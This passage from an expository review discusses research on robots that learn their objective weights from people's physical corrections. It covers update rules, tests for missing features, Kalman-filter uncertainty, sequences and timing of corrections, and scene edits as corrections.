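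The simulations allowed the table weight only two values, 0 and 1, so that the QMDP solution could be computed with a full belief over the weights. The correct value, 1, had a starting probability of 0.1. Bajcsy et al. compared the methods by regret, the reward lost relative to the ideal path. When the simulated person pushed according to the robot's observation model, normalised regret was 0.55 for QMDP and 0.62 for the online method, or about 13% more. The results were very similar when the person ignored that model and guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. Bajcsy et al. call the online method's extra regret negligible compared with the gap between either method and impedance control.

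This is encouraging, but the comparison is an easy test for the online method. Neither method acts to gather information, so the simulation can't show what the robot loses by not doing so. The authors also chose the step size $\alpha$ so that the online method's first estimate matched the QMDP belief after one push. This removes the overshoot that the simplified Laplace formula can cause on the first update. A designer working with a real arm couldn't tune the step size this way, because they would have no QMDP solution to match.

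The other gap is the lack of a comparison with path deformation. Losey and O'Malley, two of the paper's four authors, had already shown that path deformation beats impedance control, so a stronger baseline existed. Some of learning's advantage over impedance control might have come simply from changing the plan after a push, whether or not the robot inferred a reason for it.

The journal simulations separate the two, using the laptop task. One robot only deforms its plan, and the other learns from the same deformation. After four corrections, the learning robot followed the desired path without help, whereas the person was still correcting the deforming robot at the seventh. Learning also took less effort. (One sentence in the journal version has the person expending "more effort with Learning", but this must be a slip, because the caption of the chart and the paragraph that follows both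 give the opposite result.)

The simulated person had a precise path in mind and the robot knew the right features, so this is still close to the best case. The 2019 study by Losey and O'Malley made a similar comparison with real people, but used their later learning method and a three-joint wrist robot. Learning led to lower cost and less interaction time than path deformation in all three tasks, including one in which the path was right but the timing was wrong.

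Learning had a smaller advantage over the robot that handed over control during contact. Learning did significantly better on cost and interaction time when the path was wrong, but not when the timing was wrong. Participants rated the two about equally for effort, at 5.1 for learning and 4.9 for handing over control, while path deformation got 1.4. Some of the large effort gap in the 2017 survey may therefore come from how tiring it is to push against a spring, which a robot can avoid without learning.

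In simulation, handing over control could work better than learning from corrections. Losey and O'Malley gave the robot a feature for its distance from a hot stove but none for its distance from the person. When the simulated person pushed the arm away from their body, the robot treated the push as information about the stove. Learning did worse as the missing feature mattered more, until the robot that learned nothing had a lower cost and fewer corrections.

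## When a push misleads the robot

The 2017 rule updates the weight of every feature that a push changes, as if the person had intended every change. But people can't push a seven-joint arm that precisely. They may also be reacting to something the robot has no feature for, or correcting a side effect of their last push. From 2018, the same researchers and others worked on these problems by changing the update rule or asking people for a different kind of input.

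### Side effects

Suppose a person pushes down to bring the mug closer to the table and accidentally tilts it. The push changes the table-distance feature by 20 and the tilt feature by 5. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the 2017 rule changes their weights by 5 and 1.25. Losey and colleagues call the accidental change to the tilt weight unintended learning. The person then has to notice the mistake and push again to undo it.

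Their remedy assumes that the person means to correct just one feature at any moment. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so here the weights change by (5, 0). At the next time step, the person can correct a different feature. The idea dates from early 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reproduces the abstract of the original paper.

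This rule is a shortcut for a more careful test. If the person wants a different weight on feature $i$ and nothing else, an ideal push would change the feature counts just as the robot's own best path would if that weight moved slightly:

$$J_i = \frac{\partial \Phi(\xi_R)}{\partial \hat\theta_i}$$

The robot should then choose the feature for which $|J_i \cdot \Delta\Phi|$ is largest, where $\Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)$ is the change the push made. The derivative $J_i$ is difficult to compute in real time, so Losey and colleagues assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. That can be wrong, as in the earlier two-path example, where lowering the mug also made the arm move faster. The shortcut also requires all the features to be on a common scale, because otherwise switching from centimetres to metres could change which feature appears to have changed most.

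In simulation, a person wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body too. On average, they corrected the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it followed the new rule and updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

Losey and colleagues then tested both rules with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot had weights for speed, height above the table and the cup's tilt. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other both the height and tilt weights were. The table compares updating one weight at a time with updating them all.

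| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Tilt on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The rule improved the robot's learning but had no significant effect on how long or how hard people pushed. Participants did report less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned.

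A plausible explanation for the worse height result, which the study didn't test, is that when a push tilts the cup more than it lowers it, the robot learns only about tilt and discards what the push conveyed about height. The researchers also told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so some may have pushed more carefully, which a person at home might not know to do.

The problem is still open. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) also starts from the difficulty that one correction changes many features at once.

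### Features the robot doesn't have

Choosing among the robot's features can't help if the right one is missing, as it was in the stove simulation. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for a robot to notice this and learn less from the push.

Their test relies on people not wasting effort. Someone who wants the mug lower will push it more or less straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the mug drops a little, they probably wanted something else. After each push, the robot therefore searches for the smallest push $u_H^*$ that would have produced the same feature counts, and compares it with the real one:

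$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for a seven-joint arm. If a push has a squared effort of 100 (again an invented figure) and its lowest-effort equivalent has a squared effort of 98, $\hat\beta$ is 1.75. If the equivalent's squared effort is only 30, $\hat\beta$ falls to 0.05, and the push looks unrelated to anything in the robot's model.

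To turn $\hat\beta$ into a probability of relevance, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people who each tried to correct one particular feature. They then computed $\hat\beta$ as if the robot did or did not have that feature. Relevant pushes had a significantly higher $\hat\beta$ on average ($p$ = 0.0017), though the values varied a lot. Irrelevant pushes still changed the robot's known features noticeably, so the 2017 rule would have learned from them.

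In the notation used so far, the new update is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\, w\, \Delta\Phi$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probability that the push was relevant. If the robot is certain of relevance, $w$ is 1 and this is the 2017 rule. If it is certain of irrelevance, the weights don't change. One weakness is that $w$ also depends on the size of the feature change. The model expects irrelevant pushes to change the features only slightly, so a large sideways shove can look relevant even when it fails the effort test.

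In the user study, another 12 people corrected a cup that the robot carried too high or at the wrong angle. The robot only sometimes had the feature they were correcting. When it didn't, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one using the 2017 rule ($p$ = 0.001). When it did, the two had practically the same regret ($p$ = 0.9991).

This is good evidence that the effort test works in a familiar setting. The calibration data and the study involved the same kind of arm carrying a cup, and the objects stayed in the same places throughout the study. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that an inefficient push may mean the person intended to correct "nothing at all". That would include accidental bumps, but their participants all pushed on purpose, so the experiments don't show whether the test detects accidental bumps.

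*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, identifies a deeper limit. Sometimes a person pushes for a reason the robot has no feature for, but the push happens to fit a known feature fairly well, so the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. Adding features makes this more likely, because the robot then has more ways to explain any push. It would need much more human input to detect that no single objective explains all of it.

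Ignoring a push limits the damage, but the robot still doesn't do what the person wants. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead stops when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold and asks the person to teach it the missing feature. For example, to teach it to avoid a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

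Each of these movements is a feature trace, and the feature should fall steadily along it. A trace of 50 states therefore gives 1,225 comparisons between a state where the feature is higher and one where it is lower, so a small neural network can learn the feature from a handful of traces. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and learns from it using the one-at-a-time rule.

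On a seven-joint arm, the method did well at learning features such as distance from the table or a laptop, but worse at learning a more complicated one that penalized passing between two objects. A designer still had to choose the network's inputs. The researchers found it "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together, so they used one or the other for each feature. The robot also has to interrupt its task to be taught, which gives up part of what made the 2017 method attractive. In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues built on the approach and used it as their baseline.

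### How sure the robot is

The robot in the 2017 paper keeps only its best guess at the weights. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give an example of the trouble this causes. A person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop, and because a table is nearby, the robot learns to avoid both. The person may be happy for the coffee to pass over the table. With a single estimate, the robot can't record that it has good evidence about the laptop but poor evidence about the table.

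Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The update looks almost the same as before:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + K^t\big[\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big]$$

The fixed step size $\alpha$ has become a matrix $K$, the Kalman gain, which the robot recalculates for each correction. It also keeps a covariance matrix $P$, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related. With $\bar P = P + M$, the two formulas are

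$$K = \bar P H^\top (H \bar P H^\top + N)^{-1}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)\,\bar P$$

$H$ describes how the feature counts of the best path change with the weights, $N$ is the noise in people's corrections, and $M$ accounts for drift in people's preferences.

Consider the simplest case, with one weight, no drift ($M = 0$), and $H$, $N$ and the starting $P$ all equal to 1. The gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Later corrections count for less because the robot already has evidence from earlier ones. The simplified Laplace formula from 2017 lacks this effect. If $M$ is above zero, the gain levels off above zero, so the robot can still follow a person who changes their mind.

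The robot can also act on its uncertainty. While learning, it can choose starting positions or object layouts in which it would learn the most from a correction. After the person stops correcting it, it can plan for the worst plausible weights, which in the coffee example means staying away from the table.

Losey and O'Malley tested this only on simulated people, who moved one point of the path towards where they wanted it. The robot learned faster with the Kalman filter than with the fixed step size, even though these corrections violated the filter's assumption of unbiased noise. But the robot learned between repetitions of the task, so the test doesn't show how well it would learn from a push in the middle of a movement.

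The robot also can't detect a missing feature from the covariance. It can compute the new $P$ before the person makes the correction, so an unexpected push reduces its uncertainty just as much as an expected one. It becomes more confident about which of its objectives is right without checking whether any of them is. A robot would need both the Kalman filter, which handles the first uncertainty, and the relevance test, which handles the second.

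### Other pushes, and the time before a push

The 2017 rule also treats each push as independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives an example in which this misleads the robot. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person can push only one arm at a time, and moving it away from the wet area squeezes or stretches the bag until they move the other arm too. A robot that looks at the first push alone concludes that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

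The proposed method scores a whole sequence of $K$ pushes for each candidate set of weights:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \rho^{K-i}\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H^i) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_H^i\rVert^2$$

The score includes every intermediate path, discounts older ones by $\rho$, and subtracts effort. The robot compares this score with the best possible score under the same weights in $K$ pushes. If the score falls only slightly short, the robot treats those weights as likely. Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow, so the robot does it in advance for each candidate set of weights.

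Nine people each corrected the two arms in five episodes. The researchers gave the robot only three sets of weights to choose from, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The robot was right 82.22% of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53.33% when it used only the final path, and 31.11% when it treated the pushes as independent. The independence assumption therefore left it no better than guessing in this task, which the researchers chose because a single push can't fix one thing without making another worse. With one simulated robot to correct, the final path alone worked about as well as the sequence.

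The 2017 robot also learns nothing from the time when nobody is touching it. If someone watches it for ten seconds before pushing, those ten seconds don't affect the weights, although they suggest that the early part of the movement was acceptable. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied whether the moment when a person intervenes is informative. They used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shaped blocks into holes, and tried to infer where each person wanted the block to go.

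Timing helped when combined with where the person first gripped the robot and which way they started to move it. It stopped helping once the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, when the hand is usually near the goal anyway. It also added nothing if the robot waited to see where the person let go. So timing is mainly useful for understanding a correction before it is complete.

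The same data are also relevant to the assumption that people push because the robot is doing something wrong. In their earlier analysis, Wang and colleagues found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. An unnecessary push is deliberate, so it passes the test for intent, but a robot that learns from it will make correct weights wrong. The size of this problem in ordinary use is uncertain, because participants believed that their bonus depended on the robot's success, which may have encouraged them to intervene.

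In November 2026, Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald used 876 of these corrections to learn from what happened both before and after a person intervened. They turned each correction into comparisons, assuming that the person's path after the intervention was better than the path the robot had planned. They also assumed that the robot's behaviour before the intervention either got steadily worse or improved for a while and then got worse. They trained a neural network to give each moment a value that fitted these comparisons.

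The researchers judged each value by how well it identified the person's goal and predicted the time left until the person stepped in. The goal score below is a divergence between the inferred and target probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. The figures come from when the researchers were choosing model settings.

| Comparisons used | Goal divergence | Error in predicted time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
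| Corrected path against plan, moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Corrected path against plan, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Rise, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The person's actions after stepping in were the best guide to the goal, and the steady decline beforehand was the best guide to timing. In the final comparison, a model that combined the two did well at both, including for people left out of its training data, but it was not significantly better at either than the best single source.

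The 2017 method's reward is a weighted sum, $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. When Wang and Fitzgerald used a weighted sum in place of the neural network, the divergence for the moment-by-moment comparison rose from 0.073 to 1.574. This is a reason to doubt that a weighted sum is adequate for carrying a mug, though not proof, because their features differ from those in the 2017 paper. Their training also used the correct goal for every correction, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have, and they have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

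### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a careful push in full context can be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui and colleagues let the person change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same movement while the person, using an extended reality headset that shows virtual objects, rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. Because the arm's path hasn't changed, whatever the person moved must explain why the movement was unacceptable before.

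They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a nearby cup that it could ignore. When the examples consisted of moving the robot, all of their models marked the area around both objects, not just the laptop, as one to be avoided. When the examples consisted of moving the laptop, a model that described each object by its type and its position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the correct feature. Two models that were more flexible marked too wide an area, and feature expansive reward learning failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

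Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves and have yet to run a user study, so nobody knows whether other people would make such clean edits. A robot that learned this way outside a headset would also have to work out which changes were meant as corrections, as it does with pushes, because people move their laptops for many reasons that have nothing to do with the robot.
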